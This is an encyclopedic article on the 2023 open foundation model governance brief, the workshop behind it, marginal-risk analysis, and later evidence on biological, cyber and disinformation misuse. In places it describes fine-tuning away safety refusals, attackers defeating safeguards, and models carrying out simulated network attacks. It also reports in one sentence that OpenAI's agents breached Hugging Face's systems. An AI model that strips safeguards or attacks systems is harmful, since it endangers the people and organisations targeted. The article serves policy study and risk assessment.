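# "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" and the 2023 workshop on responsible open models

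## The 2023 workshop and the publications that followed

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* is the title of two short publications by the same ten researchers, eight of whom were then at Princeton or Stanford. One is a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), dated 13 December 2023. The other is an article published in the journal *Science* on 11 October 2024. Both discuss what governments should do about AI models that anyone can download, run and alter.

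In the brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) made two arguments to lawmakers. The first was that before restricting open foundation models, governments should assess their marginal risk, meaning the risk that open release adds to what closed models or older technologies such as search engines already allow. They thought the evidence of added risk was quite limited for many kinds of misuse. Their second argument was that laws can burden open developers most even if they never mention openness. A rule that makes every developer responsible for what users do with a model has this effect, because open developers cannot see or stop their users.

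These questions mattered in practice in late 2023, when legislators in Brussels and Washington were deciding whether downloadable models needed rules of their own. Regulating too little could allow the release of a harmful model that nobody could take back, while restrictions based on mistaken fears would hurt the small firms and researchers who cannot build such models themselves.

### What counts as open

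A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The standard examples in 2023 were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Training sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights, which are in effect the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a general model a new language or a medical specialty, but it can also remove the refusals that the original developer trained into it.

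Between keeping a model in-house and giving everything away lie several intermediate arrangements. Bommasani and colleagues set them out on a scale that they adapted from the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman:

| What outsiders get | Example in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) |
| Use through a website | Pi (Inflection) |
| Use through a programming interface (API), so that other software can send requests | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
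| The same, plus fine-tuning through the API | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| Weights, training data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, training data and code, without limits on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

"Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if its data and code stay secret. By this definition, Llama 2 is open and GPT-3.5 is not. The standard for open-source software is stricter and forbids restrictions on particular users or uses. Llama 2 does not meet it, because Meta's licence excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The gap remained in 2026, when a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the official definition of open-source AI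 asks for.

The line is drawn at the weights because a developer that releases them loses much of its control over the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. A longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), describes what a developer gives up by releasing the weights. The developer can ask download sites to remove the files, but existing copies survive and users can share them. It does not see what people do with the model on their own computers. It can write limits into the licence, but a malicious user will ignore them. Some monitoring is still possible, because many people run open models on dedicated hosting services such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. These services know which models they are running, so a developer could work with them to watch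 for abuse.

Bommasani and colleagues conceded that the distinction between open and closed models is less sharp than it looks in the table. Attackers can get past the safeguards of closed models too, and a customer with permission to fine-tune a closed model can train some of its safeguards away. A hostile group could also use published data and code to train a comparable model without obtaining the original weights. Bommasani and colleagues therefore doubted that a legal definition should be based on weights alone.

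### Lawmakers and open models in 2023

A leak brought the question to Congress. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to approved researchers. Within days the whole model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In a letter of 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, what risk assessment the company had done before the release. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered API access instead, and under what conditions it would withhold a model from the public. Three weeks earlier, the same subcommittee had heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed with calls for a new AI regulator, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is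 a threat*.

The senators granted that outsiders with full access can find and fix flaws, and that closed development threatens to entrench the largest firms. But they complained that a company can update a centralised model when abuse appears, whereas LLaMA would remain available to criminals for good. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. This example compares an open model with a closed one, but the brief would also call for a comparison with what people can do without either, and any fraudster can write such a note by hand.

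In Europe, exemptions for open models were still in dispute as negotiators finished the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In December, "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" reported that open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating point operations, a measure of the computation used in training, appeared to be exempt. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study open weights and report to the president, but took no position on them. The Partnership on AI, a body that drafts guidelines for the industry, had meanwhile recommended against open release of the most capable models. Britain's competition authority found, however, that open release was the most common choice for publicly disclosed models as of August 2023.

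### The workshop of 21 September 2023

Less than six weeks before the executive order, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) held an online Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton organised it with Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford. That day, in *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that open models "have a place" among the ways of releasing AI, and that openness is compatible with responsible release. They feared that a closed path could concentrate power more than anything in the history of capitalism, but acknowledged that open models might be easier to misuse.

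Joelle Pineau, who was head of AI research at Meta and a professor at McGill University, gave the keynote. According to Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, Pineau argued that sharing PyTorch, an open-source machine learning framework, with as many people as possible had sped up the work and improved its quality. Pineau added that outside scrutiny makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard. Pineau also said that Meta began every AI project intending to release each component, but sometimes held back because the research failed or because of other concerns. The talk also covered the guardrails around several releases, including LLaMA, whose protections the senators had called minimal three months earlier.

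Three panels followed, each with four speakers, on principles, practices and policy. On the first, William Isaac of Google DeepMind said that a very open release makes a model harder to steer afterwards, while a very closed one limits what the wider community learns from it. "It is not costless to release highly-capable systems out into the public," Isaac added. The other panellists leaned towards openness. Peter Henderson of Princeton suggested that government bodies could adopt open models more easily because they can inspect them. Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence described risks such as fraud, but thought the open-source community had often policed risky practices well. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chief executive, pointed out that liability for harm remained unsettled even for ordinary closed-source software.

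The second panel featured people who build and distribute models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, argued that responsible development requires openness. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-NeoX, made the weaker but more defensible claim that not everyone needs to be fully transparent, but someone does, because many policy questions can't be answered otherwise. Melanie Kambadur of Meta described the safety training and adversarial testing behind Llama 2.

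Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, whose research had shown that specially constructed inputs can evade models' safety filters, concluded that closed models are not guaranteed to be more secure than open ones. Kolter argued that some of these weaknesses were "unpatchable bugs", so people should treat the models as tools and keep a human in the loop. If Kolter is right, open release adds less risk than it would if closed models were perfectly guarded. But this does not make open models safer, and a company can still cut off someone it finds abusing its closed model.

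On the policy panel, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, saw a familiar pattern of incumbents resisting a useful form of openness. Peter Cihon of GitHub, the code-sharing site, thought the analogy with software was limited because models with broad capabilities place more responsibility on their developers. Cihon proposed that the EU regulate in tiers. Every open developer would assess risks and supply technical documentation, and only models above some threshold would face further duties. Cori Zarek of the U.S. Digital Service spoke about the federal government's use of open-source software.

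Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, wanted to ask whether regulation is necessary at all, given the marginal risk of foundation models relative to the world without them, before asking whether open models need special treatment. Cihon's lower tier would bind every open developer before anyone had answered these questions. But the two positions are closer than this suggests, because Ho also recommended that any regulation include adverse event reporting (a system for collecting reports of harm) and measures to encourage audits. Without such reports and assessments, it is hard to see where evidence on marginal risk would come from.

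Many of the speakers built open models or promoted open software for a living, and Klyman's account records nobody who wanted governments to stop open release. Eight of the thirteen (Biderman, Chowdhury, Cihon, Henderson, Ho, Jernite, Maffulli and Pineau) later co-signed the longer 2024 paper, so any agreement between that paper and the workshop largely reflects the views of the same people.

### From the workshop to *Science*

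The brief came out twelve weeks after the workshop, in the same week that the NTIA opened its consultation on open weights. The four organisers co-wrote the brief with Ho, Kevin Klyman (who had written the recap), Shayne Longpre, Ashwin Ramaswami, Daniel Zhang and Marietje Schaake. In *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post announcing the brief, the authors wrote that they had based it on lessons from the workshop and on their work since.

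The longer paper followed on 27 February 2024. Its twenty-five authors included everyone who wrote the brief except Schaake. Kapoor and colleagues thanked the workshop's participants for their feedback and thanked Kolter separately. They turned the brief's question about marginal risk into a six-step procedure, and they described the benefits of openness more cautiously than the brief had.

The *Science* article (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a three-page, peer-reviewed piece with the same title and ten authors as the brief. Its abstract mentions Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. The abstract notes the concern that open models might pose distinct risks, but emphasizes the second of the two arguments, that although most proposals do not mention open models by name, some may still damage the innovation around them.

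### The benefits claimed for openness

According to the brief, open models have three benefits: they distribute power, speed up innovation and make AI more transparent. People who build on an open model can decide what to use it for, a decision that the developer of a closed model makes alone. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. This freedom also worries critics, and it is limited because few organisations can train a large model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour), and they did not expect open release to make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

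The innovation case for open models rests partly on research that requires access to weights, such as studies of a model's inner workings, and partly on firms that want to adapt a model to confidential data without sharing the data. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software added €65 billion to €95 billion to the European economy, though they say that models differ fundamentally from most software. Kapoor and colleagues later called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and noted that open developers generally lack the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. The brief therefore asks for rigorous evidence of added risk but accepts the benefits on weaker evidence. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, has since provided some evidence on price, reporting in September 2026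 that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a capability index at 60% of the price.

The authors had a direct measurement of only one benefit, transparency. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues had launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, and six of the brief's ten authors worked on it. The index scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items, such as the wages they pay workers who prepare their data. The average score across ten developers was 37, and open developers scored about 20 points higher than closed ones.

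The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, was published in December 2025 and covers thirteen companies. It finds that the five with open flagship models still outscore the eight with closed ones, overall and in every domain. The individual scores imply averages of about 50 and 35. But the lead depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. AI21 Labs scored 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Without IBM, the open average falls to 39. The median score for the five open developers is 32, below the closed group's 37. Open developers also have a small built-in advantage, because one of the index's 100 points is for releasing model weights.

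Meta's score fell the most among the open developers, from 60 in 2024. Stricter questions may explain part of the drop, since the index team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, but Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the team, including Bommasani, Klyman and Liang, warned against assuming that a company that releases weights will be open about anything else. Weights let outsiders test a model but reveal little about the data and labour that went into it. Among the thirteen companies, only IBM described its training data well enough for others to replicate it. Writer, a closed developer, scored 72, ahead of every open developer except IBM.

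## How marginal risk is judged

Bommasani and colleagues centre the debate on how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies such as search engines. The comparison with closed models isolates the effect of releasing the weights, while the comparison with search engines measures the effect of the technology as a whole.

### Two baselines, two margins

Each comparison is a difference in expected harm, meaning the harm of every possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. For one kind of misuse, let H(open) be the expected yearly harm when a model's weights are public. Let H(closed) be the harm when the same model is available only through its developer's service, and H(old) the harm when people have only older tools. Then:

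- marginal risk against closed models = H(open) − H(closed)
- marginal risk against older technology = H(open) − H(old)

The gap between the two results is H(closed) − H(old), the harm that the model would add even if its developer kept the weights.

An example with invented figures shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that people cause 100 equally harmful incidents a year with existing tools, 108 when a closed model is available, and 112 when an open one is.

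| Invented figures | Incidents a year | With a defence that halves all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 100 | 50 |
| Closed model available | 108 | 54 |
| Open model available | 112 | 56 |
| Margin against existing tools | 12 | 6 |
| Margin against the closed model | 4 | 2 |

An opponent of open release could cite the 12 incidents the open model adds, its developer could cite the 4 that openness adds, and both would be correct. If lawmakers banned open release but left the closed model on sale, they would prevent only those 4. The other 8 are a reason to regulate foundation models in general.

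The last column shows why Bommasani and colleagues often prefer to act at a choke point, a later step on the way to harm, such as the platform that distributes a fake image. A defence there that halves all incidents also halves both margins, and it prevents 56 incidents a year, most of them unrelated to the model. Real defences may work less evenly. A filter built to catch old scams might miss more of the new ones, and the margins would then shrink by less than half. Openness would still matter with the defence in place, since closing the model would prevent 2 more incidents.

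As Kolter's argument at the workshop implied, openness adds less risk if closed models are poorly guarded, because H(closed) is then higher. In its comments to the NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, cited research in which fewer than 100 harmful training examples largely undid the safeguards of both Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Safeguards have improved since, but a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence, still found that sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. CDT also showed how a closed developer can still act after a safeguard fails, citing a company that blocked a user who had imitated President Biden in robocalls with its closed voice generator.

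CDT proposed another baseline: the smaller specialised models that are already public and hard to contain. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other reference points, even hypothetical ones. The right baseline depends on the question. A lawmaker considering a ban on open release needs to compare open models with closed ones, whereas one who wants to know whether AI has made fraud worse needs to compare AI with older tools.

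### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step procedure from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst goes through it separately for each kind of misuse, such as spear-phishing (sending fraudulent emails tailored to their victims).

1. **Threat.** The analyst describes the misuse, how it would work, and who would attempt it with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency will write different emails to different people.
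2. **Existing risk.** How much spear-phishing goes on without open models?
3. **Existing defences.** These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** If a filter stops a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, the model adds little. The analyst looks for cases in which open models make something new possible, or in which the volume of abuse would overwhelm the existing defences.
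5. **Ease of new defences.** Defenders will respond, sometimes with the help of the same models, so the analyst estimates how much of the added risk would remain after they do.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance about future capabilities, the cost of running a model or the speed at which criminals adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, against these steps. They judged six incomplete. Four of them, on spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons, lacked the fourth step. These gaps don't make the studies wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues noted, but the studies can't show on their own that open models increase the risk to society.

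The procedure does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two cases and found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented to them. The procedure covers only anticipated kinds of deliberate misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. It also provides no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release, so a developer who completes all six steps still has to decide what level of risk is worth taking.

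### Little evidence of risk, or evidence of little risk

Having little evidence of added risk is different from having evidence that the added risk is small, and the two support different policies. Suppose two studies each estimate that an open model adds 4 incidents a year (these figures are also invented). A small study gives a range from 30 fewer incidents to 38 more, and a large one gives a range from 3 more to 5 more. Only the large study shows that the added risk is low. The small study's results are compatible with a serious problem, so a lawmaker learns little from them.

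Bommasani and colleagues call rigorous evidence of marginal risk "quite limited." They add that this "does not mean" open models pose no risk, so the brief is not proof that open models are safe.

The authors were less guarded in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, where they called the evidence for several supposed risks, including biological and cyber risks, overstated. Kapoor and colleagues went further when they gave automated searches for software flaws a low rating, because that is a claim that the added risk is small. They said this rating assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically as models improve. Such a rating needs revisiting whenever models improve.

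### Baselines that move

A baseline that includes the newest models shifts with every release. Suppose five open models are released in turn and each adds 4 incidents a year. An analyst who compares each model only with the one before it will report a marginal risk of 4 incidents a year every time and may approve all five, although together they add 20.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this problem in 2025, when the company released the open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. They compared the result with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. Because a developer can do little once the weights are released, they relied on such comparisons more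 than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They concluded that the marginal risk was small, but warned that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

The details of the comparison matter as much as the choice of baseline. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent the most that an attacker could get out of the closed model. This assumes that o3's safeguards fail completely. If they stop some attackers, openness adds more risk than the comparison shows. The comparison with other open models overstates the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

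One remedy for drift is a fixed baseline. The brief's baseline of search engines works, provided that nobody counts last year's open models as "pre-existing technology". Likewise, a model reaches OpenAI's internal threshold for high biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, towards creating a known biological threat. This threshold also guards against drift only if OpenAI does not add newly released models to what novices would otherwise have.

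Closed baselines also change. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model that looked near the closed frontier in March would have looked well behind it in May, even though it was no less dangerous.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Eight days after the workshop, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observed in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that an open release cannot be undone, even if the model turns out to be unusually useful to hackers or terrorists. Waiting for evidence is therefore risky, and more so for open models.

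Suppose a developer expects a new model to add 4 incidents a year, but it adds 40 in its first year. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it, which limits the total to 40. If it is open, copies remain in circulation and add another 40 incidents each year until defences improve or people stop using it. A developer can start with a closed release and publish the weights later, but can't do the reverse.

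Seger and colleagues therefore recommended gathering evidence before the irreversible step of open release. In a staged release, a developer offers progressively larger versions of a model through an API and watches how people use and misuse each one. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, that is a warning, because users of an open version could remove them all. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that delay may let competitors take the market and makes people who would benefit from the model wait.

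They too considered marginal risk. One of their factors, taken from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, is "counterfactual possession", the likelihood that an attacker would obtain the same knowledge without the release. This is the same as the brief's question about pre-existing technology. They also granted that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. Their disagreement with Bommasani and colleagues is about what to do while the evidence is missing.

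### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers can use an estimate of marginal risk to judge how much harm openness adds, but they still have to decide who should produce the estimate and whether a model may be released without one. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research that is independent of developers. Governments could then consider further measures if the uncertainty falls and the added risk proves significant. CDT was more explicit that evidence of likely and severe harm should come before policy. It argued that, to protect civil liberties and scientific progress, American government has traditionally been limited in how aggressively it may intervene without a specific risk.

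Seger and colleagues put the burden on the developer to assess the risks before release, including what others could do by fine-tuning the model. They want governments to enforce this when the stakes are high enough. If nobody has any evidence, their rule would delay a release that CDT's rule would allow.

One practical reason to make developers do the testing is that few outside critics could repeat Wallace and colleagues' experiment, which assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and used OpenAI's own most effective training methods. But a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, which is why Kapoor and colleagues asked for independent research. A sensible arrangement would require developers to test their models and let outsiders check the work.

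The post announcing the brief had already addressed part of this dispute. It said that a preference for evidence is no reason to ignore risks that might arise later, and it called investment in early-warning indicators important. It advised caution, until there is evidence of such risks, about policies that curb the benefits of open models "while doing nothing to reduce their harms".

That is good advice, but it is easy to accept, since hardly anyone would defend a rule that has costs and no effect on harm. Rules that would reduce both the benefits and the harms are more difficult. A warning that comes after release can prompt new defences but can't bring back the weights. Closed models may be the most useful early-warning indicator available. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities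 become available without the same safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the gap was less than a year in late 2025, so defenders would have to prepare quickly.

### From the brief to government and industry

The American government adopted marginal reasoning in July 2024, when NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered. The agency distinguished measures aimed at open models from measures aimed at AI risks in general, and called this distinction the touchstone of its analysis. According to a summary by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks instead.

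FedScoop reported that the agency also described how the monitoring should work. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it, and may eventually act on it, possibly by restricting access to models. It could compel audits and disclosures where appropriate, including from closed developers, to collect the evidence. Those who want restrictions would still bear the burden of proof, but the government would be responsible for finding out whether they are right.

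By 2026 the mainstream account included the objection about drifting baselines. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) summarised the evidence with more than 100 other experts, under a mandate from the countries that had attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park. They accepted that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but warned that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one.

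Both points reappear in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published later in 2026. The guidelines tell developers to run two kinds of analysis before releasing weights. One estimates the worst that attackers could do by modifying the model, and the other compares the model with existing tools and closed models. Scrutiny should increase as a model approaches the closed frontier, from simplified evaluation for models well below it to the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that surpass it.

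On its own, that ranking would drift, because a jump by closed models would move an unchanged open model into a lighter category. Tse and colleagues add two safeguards. Developers must suspend the release of any model that crosses fixed "red lines", such as in cyber offence or biology, and they should periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. For intermediate risks, Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release, much as Seger and colleagues had. Z.AI took this approach with its GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access came next, and the company published the weights last.

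Tse and colleagues also write that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. They cite the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which predates OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. That study shows that a developer can make the comparison before release, but one example is little evidence of how many others do.

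## What the brief found on each kind of misuse, and the evidence since

Bommasani and colleagues considered the marginal risk of open models for six kinds of misuse, with about a paragraph on each and no experiments of their own. They mostly argued that a freely available model adds little harm if something other than the model holds attackers back. This argument applies much better to some of the six than to others.

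### Disinformation

Bommasani and colleagues accepted that foundation models may make persuasive falsehoods cheaper to produce. The developer of a closed model may be better placed to refuse requests for disinformation, but they doubted that refusals could work, because disinformation is hard to define. A propagandist and a newspaper columnist might ask for the same article. They also argued that the hard part of an influence campaign is spreading the material, so they saw the online platforms that control how far a post travels as the place to stop a campaign. They knew of no empirical evidence that open models make a society more susceptible to influence campaigns.

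Tse and colleagues argued in 2026 that open release weakens this choke point. A company that runs a closed model can add a watermark or other label to whatever the model generates, but people who run an open model themselves can leave the labels off. The material is then harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise, which Tse and colleagues believe makes large campaigns cheaper and helps them reach more people.

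The mechanism is plausible, but they cite no study in which campaigns using open models reached or persuaded more people than campaigns using closed models or paid writers. The brief cites no such comparison either, so its verdict still rests on reasoning about where the bottleneck is.

### Biological risk

On biological weapons, Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence of risk weak. Several studies had reported that language models give out dangerous information but had not mentioned that the same information was available on Wikipedia and from the US National Academies. An attacker would also have to produce a pathogen in a laboratory and deploy it, which takes expertise, equipment and practical experience. They suggested trying to stop attackers at the sale of made-to-order genetic sequences, where suppliers can screen their customers.

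The best test of the claim about practical experience is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI models, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

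Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

Other results tended to favour the AI group. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis designed after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices can do in a laboratory, but so few people finished the core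 tasks that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The trial compared AI with older tools, and all the AI models came from companies' own services, so it did not measure the effect of open release. It is still relevant to open models because Hong and colleagues used versions without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which gave participants some of the freedom that users of open models have.

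OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, described above, did address open release, though it tested models, not people. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss for maximum capability and ran it on four biology tests. It beat the closed model o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but was clearly ahead of all of them only at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

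Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They cautioned that the results were noisy and varied from test to test, and that most tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. They also noted that an attacker with better data and tools might get more out of the model, and that test scores leave out practical differences, such as how easily people can run or adapt a model. On the other hand, the laboratory trial suggests that models that do well on biology tests may not help a beginner much in the lab.

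Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is one safeguard that might survive open release. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report other experiments in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering. Bommasani, Klyman and Longpre co-wrote both that paper and the brief.

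The trial and the gpt-oss study both cover models from mid-2025, and open models have improved considerably since. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. GLM-5.2 also blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, and people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

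An overall score does not measure a model's skill in biology, let alone how much it would help a novice. But the 5.2% in the trial does not show what people could do with the open models of late 2026. Screening buyers of genetic sequences remains useful whichever model an attacker has. Wallace and colleagues themselves called for more investment in society's resilience to biological threats.

### Cybersecurity

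The brief did not name a choke point for cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues expected open models to make attacks faster and better, but also expected defences to improve. Google had recently shown that code models greatly improve the detection of flaws in open-source software. They thought security could improve overall if defenders had widespread access to open models and there was public and private investment in tools for finding flaws.

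In 2025, models still looked weak at cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any security test, and that no model could complete an attack on their simulated networks without hints. That had changed by July 2026, when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described tests of a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

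Several organisations have estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones. The main estimate for cyberattacks comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares each open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well. The research group Epoch AI publishes similar estimates in *Open-weight models*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate for that model.

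| Source | Open models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

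The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models, so the table does not show a steady trend. A gap in months also doesn't show how much closed models improved during those months. After the large jumps of April 2026, the most capable American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI also found that, in 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, the best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running their own code on the target, in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. But the closed models were tested with their safeguards disabled, so an ordinary criminal customer would get less from them than the scores imply.

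Open models are also cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable on that test, but an attacker who can tolerate many failed attempts may still prefer it.

Defenders have gained too, as the brief expected. Aspen Digital reported that GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models on tests of security investigation and flaw-finding, at half the cost. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Cisco released open models that search code for vulnerabilities, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article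 called this overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

Research on the Firefox browser supports the critic's point about speed. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. This lets outsiders check the fix, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the flaw on computers that have not been updated. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

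The brief was right that open models would help defenders, but nobody has shown that this help offsets the help to attackers. The longer 2024 paper's low rating of automated searches for software flaws is also now less certain. Defenders' better access to the best tools now depends on a lead of some months, and the jumps of 2026 may have upset the balance between attack and defence.

### Spear-phishing and voice cloning

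Bommasani and colleagues observed that both open and closed models can write convincing fraudulent emails, because the text of such an email is usually harmless on its own. They argued that the danger lies in the malicious software that comes with it. The places to stop these attacks are therefore email filters and the protections in browsers and operating systems.

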